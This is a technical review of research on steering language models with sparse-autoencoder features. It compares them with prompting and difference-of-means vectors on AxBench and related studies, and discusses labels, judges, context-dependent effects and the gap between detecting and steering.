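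The effect can also change with the steering strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct labelled "AI self-disclaimer". It got this label because it activated most strongly on the model's statements that it is only an AI. When asked about its identity, the unsteered model made such statements in 87.5% of its answers. At a steering strength of 500, about a third of the residual stream's average norm, a contemplative, philosophical voice replaced the disclaimers, and at 1,000 they disappeared altogether. Based on the label, turning the feature up should have preserved or increased them.

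Only a minority of the answers at 500 were fully coherent, so part of this change may be damage from strong steering. The switch was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B, where turning down a similar feature replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we". That result is less surprising, though, because suppressing a disclaimer feature should remove disclaimers, and the model has to write something in their place. The Qwen case is better evidence that a label can fit a feature's effect at one strength but not at another, which testing at a single strength would not show.

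### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

If labels and effects usually agreed, SAEs with more interpretable features should also be better for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs to test this, covering three language models, five SAE designs and six sparsity levels.

A language model wrote a label for a feature and then predicted which new texts would activate it. An SAE's interpretability score was the accuracy of these predictions. Another language model gave each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

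The researchers compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ. For every pair of SAEs, one checks whether the more interpretable SAE also steers better:

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

The correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering rankings was about 0.298, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no association. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of the 4,005 pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The association was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among those with many active features per token.

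Wang and colleagues then looked for a better way to choose features. They measured how much turning up a feature changes the average log-probability of the model's k most likely next tokens:

C_k = −(1/k) Σ log p_j

ΔC_k = C_k(steered) − C_k(unsteered)

ΔC_k is negative when the model becomes more certain about the next token and positive when its prediction becomes flatter. The researchers preferred features with a large change in either direction, which raised average steering scores across the three models from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, compared with 0.23–0.29 for selection by output score. The measure does not depend on which words become more likely, so it can be used to find good features for steering without knowing what any of them mean.

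After this selection, the association between interpretability and improvement in steering was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, among the features that steer best. The measurement doesn't establish this, because they correlated interpretability with the percentage improvement, not with the steering score after selection. Suppose selection raises a less interpretable SAE from 0.10 to 0.25 and a more interpretable one from 0.20 to 0.40. The first improves by 150% and the second by 100%, but the second still steers better. The earlier result, a weak positive association across whole SAEs, is therefore more useful, though it doesn't show whether an individual feature's effect matches its label.

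### Does a feature have the same effect in every context?

So far, we have treated a feature as having one effect, but later layers may process the same change differently on different prompts. Hoang and colleagues developed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) to measure how much the effect varies. They remove the same feature in up to 64 contexts where it is naturally active. In each context c, they record the change in the scores of all tokens:

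Δ_c = scores without the feature − scores with the feature

Dividing Δ_c by its length gives a direction v_c, which shows the relative changes without their overall size. The consistency of the effect is then the average cosine between the directions in different contexts:

C = average of v_c · v_c′ over all pairs of contexts

Suppose removing a feature changes the scores of "France", "Japan" and "Spain" by (−4, 1, 1) in one context and by (−8, 2, 2) in another. The second change is twice as large but has the same direction, so the cosine between the two is 1. If the second change is (1, −4, 1) instead, the cosine is −0.39. The edit moves the activation along the same decoder direction in both contexts, so any difference in the direction of the score changes arises in the layers after the edit.

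FEGA assigns each feature to the first of these classes that fits:

- one consistent direction, with C of at least 0.8
- one line, along which the effect goes one way in some contexts and the opposite way in others
- a few separate directions, each shared by a group of contexts
- a low-dimensional pattern, in which the effects, or their deviations from an average effect, vary along only a few dimensions

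If none of these fits even approximately, FEGA classifies the effects as diffuse when they spread over many dimensions and as undefined when they match no description. It only classifies features with measurable effects in at least eight contexts.

Hoang and colleagues applied the method to layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using three types of SAE with about 65,000 features each. The three types differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. A ReLU SAE uses a penalty, while a TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations per token. A Matryoshka Batch TopK SAE fixes the average number per token across a batch and trains several nested dictionaries at once.

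The features came from five tasks. In the first, the prompt gives a sequence of random words followed by a target word, then repeats the sequence, and the model has to supply the target again. In the second, the model has to learn arbitrary labels for groups of words, and in the third, it has to apply rules about invented categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin". In the fourth, it translates single words. The fifth uses the RAVEL test described earlier to have the model name the country a city is in.

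Hoang and colleagues call a feature value-like if it is tied to fixed information. For example, a feature for Paris may matter both in prompts about capitals and in prompts about tourist destinations. A pointer-like feature supports an operation whose content comes from the prompt, so one that helps with copying must contribute to "apple" on one prompt and to "car" on another. The pointer-like features came from the first three tasks and the value-like ones from RAVEL. Translation involves a mixture of both, and the researchers counted it with the pointer-like group.

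| Effect across contexts | Pointer-like, all SAEs | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| One line or a few separate directions | 0 | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| Low-dimensional pattern | 3 | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| Undefined | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
| Total | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

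Only 1.3% of the pointer-like features had one consistent output direction (counting a feature once for each task that selected it). Among value-like features, 0.06% did for the ReLU SAE, 1.2% for TopK and 0.3% for Matryoshka. Many more value-like features showed a low-dimensional pattern (14%, 36% and 30%, respectively). For instance, removing a feature for France might favour other countries on one prompt and other languages on another.

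We would expect pointer-like features to have scattered effects, but the figures for value-like features are harder to interpret. The selection procedure for value-like features picked 12,900 from the ReLU SAE, about a fifth of its dictionary, and many of these probably have little to do with countries. The threshold for counting a feature's effects as one consistent direction is also strict. Suppose half of a feature's squared effect is the same in every context, while the other half points in an unrelated direction each time. The average cosine is then 0.5, so the feature fails the test, even though it reliably favours the same words and might still be useful for steering.

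Features without a stable direction can still be important to the model. The joint ablation of nine features described earlier was one of twelve such ablations, each covering a different set of pointer-like features. Accuracy fell by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, always more than the average drop in the control ablations. A feature can therefore have a clear description, such as "active when the model is about to copy a word", and belong to a set that the model needs for copying, yet have no fixed direction that makes the model copy a chosen word.

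Strong steering can hide variation in a feature's natural contribution across prompts. Once the steering vector dominates the normalised activation, later layers receive nearly the same input whatever the prompt, so the output may change in the same way each time.

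## How do sparse features score against prompting and difference of means?

On AxBench, the most widely used benchmark, steering with a sparse feature does much worse than telling the model in a prompt what to include, and somewhat worse than difference of means. Researchers mostly at Stanford University released AxBench in January 2025. Later reruns gave sparse features scores two to three times higher, but part of that rise comes from changes in the test rather than better steering.

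### How AxBench works

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took the concepts in *AXBENCH* from SAE labels. Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE features, lists labels that language models wrote for the features of Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The researchers worked with the instruction-tuned versions of two of these models and drew 500 labels for each of four sites: layers 10 and 20 in Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 in the larger Gemma-2-9B. Each concept therefore comes with a sparse feature that supposedly represents it.

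The other methods need training examples, 144 for each concept. GPT-4o mini wrote 72 of them by answering ordinary instructions and working the concept into each response. The model to be steered wrote the other 72, answering without any mention of the concept.

The steering test for one concept and one method then runs as follows:

1. Draw ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of everyday requests to a chatbot.
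2. Let the steered model answer each of them in up to 128 tokens, at 14 different steering strengths.
3. Use the answers to five of the instructions to find the strength with the best score.
4. Report the score at that strength on the other five.

GPT-4o mini also acts as the judge. It gives each answer three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for whether the concept is present, whether the text is related to the instruction and whether it reads fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

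score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0. A model therefore scores 0 if it gives a perfect answer but ignores the concept, or if it writes only about the concept.

One of the paper's examples pairs the label "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" with a request to explain natural selection. Steering Gemma-2-9B with the sparse feature produced text that read like a conference review, calling natural selection a resounding success and praising the energy of its participants. The judge rated it 1, 1 and 2, for an overall score of 1.2. Prompting the model instead produced an admiring explanation of how birds' beaks evolve, which the judge rated 1, 2 and 2, for an overall score of 1.5.

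### The methods and their scores

AxBench compares about a dozen methods. These matter most here:

- **Prompting:** GPT-4o mini writes a prompt that tells the model to bring in the concept, and the researchers put it before the instruction.
- **LoReFT:** training on the 72 positive examples produces small, learned edits to the model's activations.
- **LoRA:** training on the same examples adjusts the model's weights through small added matrices.
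- **ReFT-r1:** the researchers' own new method trains a single direction to detect the concept and steer towards it at once.
- **Difference of means:** the researchers build the vector from all 144 training examples.
- **SAE:** the experimenters add the decoder direction of the feature that the label came from.
- **SAE-A:** they ignore the label's own feature and use whichever feature best separates the positive from the negative training examples.
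- **Probe:** a linear classifier learns to tell the two kinds of example apart, and its weights serve as the steering vector.

AxBench also tests detection, which involves no steering. Each method scores new texts for the presence of a concept, and its result is the probability that it scores a text with the concept higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The test set includes hard cases, which use a word related to the concept in an unrelated sense. The table averages over the four sites, and the last column shows how often each method beat the SAE on the same concept, with ties counted as half.

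| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (0–1) | Win rate against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested | 89.0% |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 | 81.8% |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 | 58.7% |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 | 50.0% |
| SAE-A | 0.157 | 0.917 | 48.8% |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 | 43.0% |

Prompting scored far higher than sparse features, and the gap was wider on the larger model. Prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, while the scores for sparse features hardly changed. Difference of means beat sparse features by much less, and the gap depended on the layer. At the earlier layer of each model, difference of means scored 0.297 against 0.177 for sparse features on the 2B model, and 0.322 against 0.191 on the 9B model. At the later layers the scores were much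 closer, at 0.178 against 0.151 on the 2B model and 0.158 against 0.140 on the 9B model.

A method that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer well. The probe is among the best detectors but steers worse than the sparse features. Choosing a better feature from the dictionary raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not make steering more successful. The higher detection score shows that the SAEs often contained a feature that fitted the description better than the labelled one.

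### What the averages hide

Sparse features average 0.165 because most answers scored exactly zero, not because the features usually steer a little. The lowest possible score above zero is 1, for an answer with three ratings of 1, and the highest is 2, so between 83% and 92% of the answers must have scored zero.

The win rates show how these zeros are spread over the concepts. AxBench also tests a vector trained directly to make the positive examples more probable, which averaged only 0.001 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. A concept with even one successful answer out of five would score at least 0.2, so at most three of the 500 concepts can have had one. Yet this method's win rate against the SAE was 32.0%. Nearly all of that must come from ties at zero, each worth half a win, so steering with the sparse feature also scored zero on roughly 63% of the concepts. On the rest it averaged about 0.4,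 which means that a minority of the labelled features at this layer worked moderately well, while the typical one had no effect that the benchmark could detect.

The table of scores also lacks a row for the unsteered model. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) reports unsteered scores of 0.15 to 0.17 on AxBench concepts for three models with eight or nine billion parameters. Unsteered models can score above zero because some concept labels, such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", are so broad that an ordinary answer may satisfy them. The paper used a different judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so its scores are not exactly comparable with those in the table. But they suggest that the SAE average of 0.165 may be no better than the score with no steering.

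### Design choices that affect sparse features

Wu and colleagues say that the labels are partly responsible for the SAE's low scores. Neuronpedia's automated labels are often skewed towards single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. A classifier that only counts words reached 0.914 on detection, close to the best methods, so most of these concepts (or at least GPT-4o mini's rendering of them) can be detected from particular words. If a label misdescribes its feature, the SAE gets a low score for failing to produce something the feature never represented. The other methods avoid this problem because they start from the label and build a direction to match it.

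Prompting and difference of means also have an advantage over the sparse feature, because GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and the steering prompts and also rated the answers. A vector trained on those examples reflects GPT-4o mini's version of the concept, which is the same version used to rate the answers. The training that produced the sparse feature used neither the concept label nor GPT-4o mini.

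For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used SAEs trained on the base model to steer the instruction-tuned version, because no others were available. The features may therefore fit the tuned model's activations less well. This mismatch is unlikely to have affected the scores much, since the 9B model had SAEs trained on its instruction-tuned version and its scores (0.191 and 0.140) were about the same as the 2B model's (0.177 and 0.151).

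The score depends on how the feature is used to steer. AxBench's main results come from adding the feature's decoder direction. When the researchers instead clamped the feature, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge, the average score fell from 0.165 to 0.088. The drop was larger on the 2B model (0.164 to 0.062) than on the 9B model (0.166 to 0.123). Taking the maximum activation from AxBench's own texts instead of from Neuronpedia made little difference.

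### Filtering out features that steer badly

Arad and colleagues blamed the poor results partly on the choice of features. They reran the benchmark on Gemma-2-9B and dropped features with a low output score, their measure of how strongly a feature promotes its own top tokens.

| Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE in the rerun, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
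| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper describes this as a nearly threefold improvement, which is true relative to AxBench's figures, but part of the gain came from rerunning the test, before any filtering. At layer 31, the rerun accounts for three quarters of the total gain (0.247 of 0.330) and the filter for the rest. At layer 20, the filter accounts for about 70%.

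Arad and colleagues suggest that the higher unfiltered scores come from a different sample of instructions or from an unstable judge. Their protocol differed in using Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and in drawing instructions from three datasets chosen to suit each concept, including one of maths problems. They also chose the steering strength by their own balance of top tokens against fluency instead of using the judge's ratings.

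The two evaluations also average ratings differently. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's three ratings and then averages across answers. Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over the five answers first and then took the harmonic mean of those averages. Suppose one answer follows the instruction but lacks the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2, and another has the concept but ignores the instruction, with 2, 0 and 2. Under AxBench's rule both answers score 0, so their average is 0. Averaging first gives 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2, although neither answer did what the benchmark requires. Averaging first never lowers a score, and it raises scores most when steering works on some answers and ruins others. This difference could account for much of the unfiltered rise, but nobody has measured how much.

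The filter also changes the test, because it removes concepts as well as features. If a method scores 0.6 on half the concepts and 0 on the other half, dropping the second half raises its average from 0.3 to 0.6 without improving steering on any concept. The scores for ReFT-r1 and prompting still cover all 500 concepts per layer, and those methods might also do better on the concepts that remain after filtering. The comparison in the table is therefore uneven, and testing the claim that filtered sparse features beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 would require rerunning both on the same concepts.

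Liu and colleagues made a more controlled comparison on the smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. They ran the official AxBench code at layer 20, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and the unfiltered features scored 0.140, close to the original 0.151. They then compared filters on the same generated texts, matching the share of concepts each filter kept. Filtering by output score did no better than using all features. In their own filter, a language model uses descriptions of a feature's inputs and outputs to predict whether the feature will steer. This filter improved the overall result by 23.2%, but sparse features still scored far below prompting, which got 0.731 at this layer in AxBench.

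Liu and colleagues also tried Arad and colleagues' rule for choosing the strength, and the score fell to 0.105. So that rule does not explain the higher scores, at least on the 2B model. They do not treat their result as a refutation, because the original improvement was on the 9B model and several things differed between the studies. Together, the two studies show that an absolute score on this benchmark means little unless the reader knows the protocol that produced it.

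The confidence measure that Wang and colleagues proposed did better than the output score in their tests, but part of this advantage may come from how they selected features. They ranked the features, divided them into tiers, tested subsets for steering and kept the best subset for each SAE.

### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen kept the benchmark but replaced its labels with tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as cooking, law and sports. They describe their May 2026 paper as a partial rebuttal.

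For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and counted the feature as present if the share exceeded a threshold. They then scored the match between feature and tag as

match = 2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN)

where TP is the number of posts with both the feature and the tag, FP the number with the feature alone and FN the number with the tag alone. With c = 1 this is the usual F1 score. Their c depends on how common the tag is, and they set it so that false alarms weigh heavily. For a tag on 5% of posts, c is about 53, so one post where the feature is present without the tag costs as much as 53 posts where it is missing. The rule therefore favours features that are strongly present on a few posts and almost never on the wrong ones. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches per forum.

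The resulting labels are plain topics such as "alcohol", "dinosaur" or "China". With these labels, sparse features from several forums steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA reference, which scored about 0.6 on this model. Prompting still did better. That comparison is fairer than one with AxBench's published figures because the researchers gave the prompted model the same labels and the same 20 instructions.

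Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with Neuronpedia's. Simple topics are evidently easier to work into an answer, whatever the method. LoRA's score comes from AxBench's original concepts and might have improved with the new labels too, so "on par with LoRA" probably overstates how well the sparse features did. The same goes for any comparison with difference of means, which was not rerun on the new labels.

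Easier labels explain only part of the result, though. The researchers also tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels and got results broadly in line with AxBench's, so their version of the test was not simply more generous. In another comparison, which used Neuronpedia labels throughout, the features their pipeline had selected steered better than random ones, even without the output-score filter. The pipeline must therefore find features that are better for steering, as well as giving them better labels.

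The concept ratings support the same conclusion. Sparse features trail prompting on the overall score, but on the concept rating alone, the gap mostly closes with the new labels and stays wide with Neuronpedia's. With the new labels, steering brings the topic into the text almost as reliably as a prompt does, but loses points on fluency or on following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen take this as evidence against the idea that the judge merely understands simple labels better. Their argument is good but not conclusive, because the rating stops at 2. If prompted texts were already close to that maximum, easier labels alone would narrow the gap.

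They also tested which parts of the pipeline matter. Leaving out the output score lowered performance only modestly. SAEs with many active features per token steered about as well as very sparse ones, although Wang and colleagues had found that interpretability and steering were most strongly linked in the sparsest SAEs. The two findings don't directly conflict, because the first is about how well SAEs steer and the second is about how well interpretability predicts steering.

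AxBench chose the steering strength separately for every method and concept, according to Wu and colleagues. Jørgensen and Hansen are therefore wrong to write that it used a single strength for all features, and to present their choice of a separate strength for each feature as a change. Their rerun did choose the strength more carefully, from 20 strengths and with 15 instructions at a time instead of five. It also used clamping, which had done worse than addition in AxBench, so clamping does not prevent good scores when the features and labels are well matched.

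### Problems with the judge

A single zero rating makes the whole score zero, so one wrong rating matters a great deal. Jørgensen and Hansen collected answers with a concept rating of 0 that a human reader might rate differently. When steered with a feature labelled "ornithology", the model wrote a biography of Walt Disney as a plain-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows. A feature labelled "cavalry" made it replace a chicken with a horse, and one labelled "training" made it draw a house out of the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth.

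The first two answers had ratings of 1 for both fluency and instruction, so a concept rating of 1 would have raised their overall scores from 0 to 1.0. The third was also rated 0 for fluency and would have failed anyway. Cases like the first two may lower the scores of sparse features more than those of other methods. Liu and colleagues found that most features promote words related to what activates them but different in meaning, and a strict judge gives no credit for a related topic. By contrast, prompted models name the concept directly.

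The scoring can also be lenient. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model steered with the "alcohol" feature replied "Bonsoir", added a warning about excessive drinking, and scored 1.5. AxBench's steering prompts include an instruction to mention the concept even where it seems out of context, so the benchmark rewards inserting a topic whether or not a reader would want it.

Limited comparisons with human raters give mild support for the model judges. In a small trial, Danish bachelor students gave some higher ratings than GPT-4o mini, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear sign that the judge favoured one method. Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 texts, and these ratings put the methods in the same order as their own judge did. None of the texts came from steering with sparse features, so the study supports ranking prompting above the other steering vectors tested,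 but does not show whether the judge scores SAEs fairly.

### Newer models and methods

Prompting also scores higher than difference of means on other models. Xenos and colleagues found that prompting scored 1.05 on Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.41 for difference of means, and 1.03 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.48. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting scored 0.97.

How well difference of means performs, however, depends on the texts used to build the vector. For ten AxBench concepts, Xenos and colleagues compared vectors built from a balanced set of examples with vectors built from a skewed set of the same size, in which about 90% of examples came from one group of topics. With the skewed set, the score for a version of difference of means that subtracts the average over all concepts fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The resulting vector mostly captured the over-represented topic and had a cosine similarity of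 0.85 with that topic's direction.

Their remedy is to keep only the parts of the vector along which the target concept varies more than the other concepts do. This raised the scores to 0.78 on Llama and 0.84 on Gemma, the best of any steering method they tested but still below prompting. Poor vectors therefore explain part of the gap between steering and prompting. The same may be true for sparse features, which this method does not use.

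Results for sparse features on newer models are mixed. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well using their pipeline and a public set of SAEs, so their success may be specific to Gemma and its SAEs. Methods that do not rely on one labelled feature do better. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) describes a search over sparse features for an edit that moves the text towards a given level of Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of educational tasks from remembering to creating. The method scored 0.950 for "understand" on AxBench's scale, against 0.752 for contrastive activation addition, a form of difference of means. But a dense version of the optimisation scored 0.907, and for "evaluate" the sparse and dense versions were practically equal at 1.399 and 1.389. Most of the gain over difference of means therefore seems to come from the optimisation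 rather than the sparse features.

In at least one narrow task, SAE-based steering also beat prompting. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports steering a model towards seven categories of question. An evaluator scored how well the output matched the intended category, and steering scored above 0.9 on four of the seven. Prompting did relatively well on two categories and scored below steering on the others. The steering scores are the best from a range of strengths, and fluency fell when steering was too strong. However, this task had a small, fixed set of targets, whereas AxBench covers hundreds of concepts with automated labels of uneven quality.

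## What does winning or losing a steering benchmark say about representations?

A steering benchmark measures how reliably a method makes a model write about a chosen concept without making the answer worse. It does not measure whether the model's activations contain information about the concept, or whether later layers use that information when the model runs without steering. A sparse feature can therefore score lower than a prompt, a difference-of-means vector or a trained vector for reasons that have little to do with how the model represents the concept.

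### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

On AxBench, linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts and among the worst for steering. Wu and colleagues also tested the direction along which activations on texts with the concept vary most. It detected concepts far less well than the probe (0.652 against 0.940) but steered slightly better (0.105 against 0.098). The rank correlation between average detection and steering scores is 0.29 across the eight methods that work through a direction, where 1 would mean that both scores rank the methods in the same order. With so few methods, a correlation of 0.29 can't be distinguished from no association.

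A probe can detect a concept perfectly using a direction that has no effect when added to the activation. For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, x₁ = c + n and x₂ = n, where c is the strength of the concept and n is unrelated to it. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals c exactly, so the best probe has weights (1, −1). But only x₁ rises when the concept appears, so difference of means gives (1, 0). If later layers compute x₁ + x₂, adding (1, −1) has no effect because the two changes cancel, but adding (1, 0) increases the sum. If later layers compute x₁ − x₂, the probe's direction steers better than difference of means. The activations at this layer are identical in both cases, so no detection test on them can determine which direction will steer better.

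The same gap between detection and steering appears with sparse features. When Wu and colleagues chose features by how well they detected the concept, detection improved greatly but steering did not. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the scores researchers use to find relevant features with the effects of steering. The largest coefficients were two orders of magnitude larger than the corresponding steering effects. When the steering strength equaled each feature's maximum activation, the coefficient had the same sign as the steering effect in only 50–76% of the cases selected by coefficient, depending on the setting. An attribution score, which estimates a feature's effect on the output, had the right sign in 93–98% of those cases.

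A low steering score is therefore not evidence that the activations lack the information. The probe's high detection score shows that they contain it, at least for the texts in the test.

### Losing to a prompt

Prompting has an advantage on AxBench that isn't evidence about sparse features. The models are instruction-tuned, so their developers trained them to follow prompts but not to respond sensibly to a vector added halfway through the network. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest the comparison can seem unfair for this reason, although they accept that the comparison matters for practical use.

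A prompt that outperforms steering with a feature may even work partly by activating that feature. Suppose a request to mention bridges raises a bridge feature at the few tokens where the topic is determined, and also raises forty other features that keep the answer relevant. Clamping the bridge feature at every token would produce worse text than the prompt does, even though the feature produces part of the prompt's effect.

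Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured what a prompt does to the activations. They took a response that the model had written under a steering prompt and ran the same words through the model with and without that prompt. The difference at each token is the edit that the prompt makes:

Δᵢ = hᵢ(with the steering prompt) − hᵢ(without it)

When they prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the edit was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. It tended to be large at sentence boundaries and at points where a flattering answer could branch off from a neutral one. Ordinary steering doesn't match this pattern because it adds the same vector at every token.

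The researchers then trained a form of steering that varies its strength:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + α λᵢ v, with λᵢ = max(0, w·hᵢ + b)

Here v is the steering vector, and w and b determine how strongly to apply it at each token. If w·hᵢ + b is −2 at an ordinary word and 3 at the end of a sentence, the method adds nothing at the first token and 3αv at the second. They trained some versions to match the activations that the prompt produces and others to make the prompted response more likely. For comparison, they trained constant vectors in the same ways. The table gives their scores on the layer 20 concepts of AxBench.

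| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, constant, trained on likelihood | 0.504 | 0.633 |
| One layer, varying, trained on likelihood | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| One layer, constant, trained to match activations | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| One layer, varying, trained to match activations | 0.367 | 0.896 |
| All layers, constant, trained to match activations | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| All layers, varying, trained to match activations | 0.871 | 1.120 |
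| Prompting | 0.720 | 1.054 |

Activation steering can beat prompting, as the best version did on both models. On the larger model, that version included the concept more often than prompting did (rated 1.202 against 1.055), but its answers were somewhat less relevant to the instruction (1.743 against 1.858).

Varying the strength was only part of the reason. With one layer on Gemma-2-9B, a constant vector trained to match the prompt's activations did as well as the varying version and far better than a constant vector trained on likelihood, so the gain in that case came from what the vector was trained to imitate. The variation mattered much more for formatting instructions, such as a request to avoid commas. When steering was trained on likelihood, Gemma-2-9B followed 13.4% of these instructions with constant steering at one layer and 66.1% with varying steering, compared with 85.7% with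 prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that a single direction cannot reproduce the prompt's effect for some of these instructions.

None of these methods used sparse features, so nobody knows how much a sparse feature would gain from better timing. But the results show that much of the performance gap between steering with a vector and prompting can depend on where and how the experimenter applies the vector. A sparse feature that loses to a prompt when applied equally at every token was tested under conditions that a prompt never creates.

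Winning is also a poor guide to the model's own directions. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how far each steering method's edit was from the prompt's edit, relative to the size of the prompt's edit, so a perfect match scores 0 and doing nothing scores 1. In Llama-3.2-3B, the single-layer methods scored above 1 at the layer where they acted, which means the steered activation was further from the prompted one than the unsteered activation was. In later layers, they scored below 1. Among the all-layer methods, the constant and varying versions both came close to the prompt's activations, but their steering vectors had low cosine similarity with each other. Quite different sets of vectors can therefore have nearly the same effect on the model.

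### Losing to difference of means

A difference-of-means vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts. If texts about weddings also tend to be festive and formal, the vector points partly towards festivity and formality. This mixture can help on a benchmark, because a festive tone makes it easier to bring a wedding into the answer. But the mixture also makes the vector less likely to match a single variable in the model.

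Removing some of this extra content can improve steering further. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues used an SAE to find the features that best separated texts with a concept from texts without it. They amplified those features, reconstructed the activations and built the concept vectors from the result. This raised the steering success rates of probes and difference of means by 4–16%. The original vectors evidently contained material that did not help steering, and the sparse features separated some of it from the concept.

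The ranking can also change from one concept to the next. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* found that a single sparse feature for anger in GPT-2 XL offered a better trade-off than an existing steering vector for anger, but the results for weddings were mixed. The experiments were informal and the team did not consider them ready for a full paper, but they illustrate why an average over hundreds of concepts may not hold for each one.

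Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that passing a difference-of-means vector through an SAE and reading off the active features gives misleading answers about what the vector contains. They built a vector for corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts and encoded it with an SAE for layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B. They then encoded a vector of zeros. Four of the five most active features were the same for both vectors, with similar activations. The strongest had an activation of 95.04 for the corrigibility vector and 89.06 for the zero vector.

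The encoder's offsets cause this. Suppose an encoder computes w·x + b for some feature, with b = 86. On texts with the concept w·x is −80, and on texts without it −84, so the feature's activations are 6 and 2, a difference of 4. The steering vector is the difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of text. Subtraction removes the large negative component that ordinary activations always have and that the offset exists to balance, which leaves w·x = 4. The encoder still adds its offset and returns 90. Doubling the vector's length gives 94, so rescaling does not help.

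Feature activations also cannot be negative. Of the features that were active on the corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the behaviour, so the steering vector should reduce them. An SAE can only set such a feature to zero, and may activate another one in its place. Mayne and colleagues found a feature that was strongly active only on the prompts without the behaviour, and a second feature whose direction was almost opposite (cosine −0.82). The second was rarely active on either kind of prompt, yet the SAE activated it when decomposing the steering vector.

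The researchers suggest encoding the two sets of activations separately and then subtracting the feature activations, which would keep the SAE's inputs ordinary and allow negative differences, but they left testing this to later work. A strange list of features for a difference-of-means vector may only mean that the SAE received a kind of input it was not trained to reconstruct, so the list does not show that the vector contains something the dictionary lacks.

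### Why a trained part can beat the whole activation

Some methods have another advantage because researchers train them to change the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz analysed this for activation patching, where whole-state patching is a natural standard of comparison. Given two inputs with different answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable film review, the effect of a patch from the second run into the first is the change in the log-odds of the second input's answer over the first's. Whole-state patching involves no training, so its effect shows what the network itself passes on through the patched site.

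One might expect a part of the activation to have at most the effect of the whole. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations at the site, and let g be the gradient of the output measure. To first order, copying all of Δ changes the output by g·Δ. Copying only the part along a direction d of length 1 changes it by

effect of d = (g·d)(d·Δ)

If we split the activation space into perpendicular directions, these effects add up to g·Δ. One direction's effect can therefore exceed g·Δ only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

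In a two-dimensional example from the paper, Δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). The whole patch changes the output by 1. The direction halfway between Δ and g is about (0.924, 0.383), and its effect is 1.307 × 0.924 = 1.207. The perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207, so the two effects sum to 1. The first direction's extra 0.207 comes from moving the second coordinate by 0.354, but switching between the two inputs does not move that coordinate.

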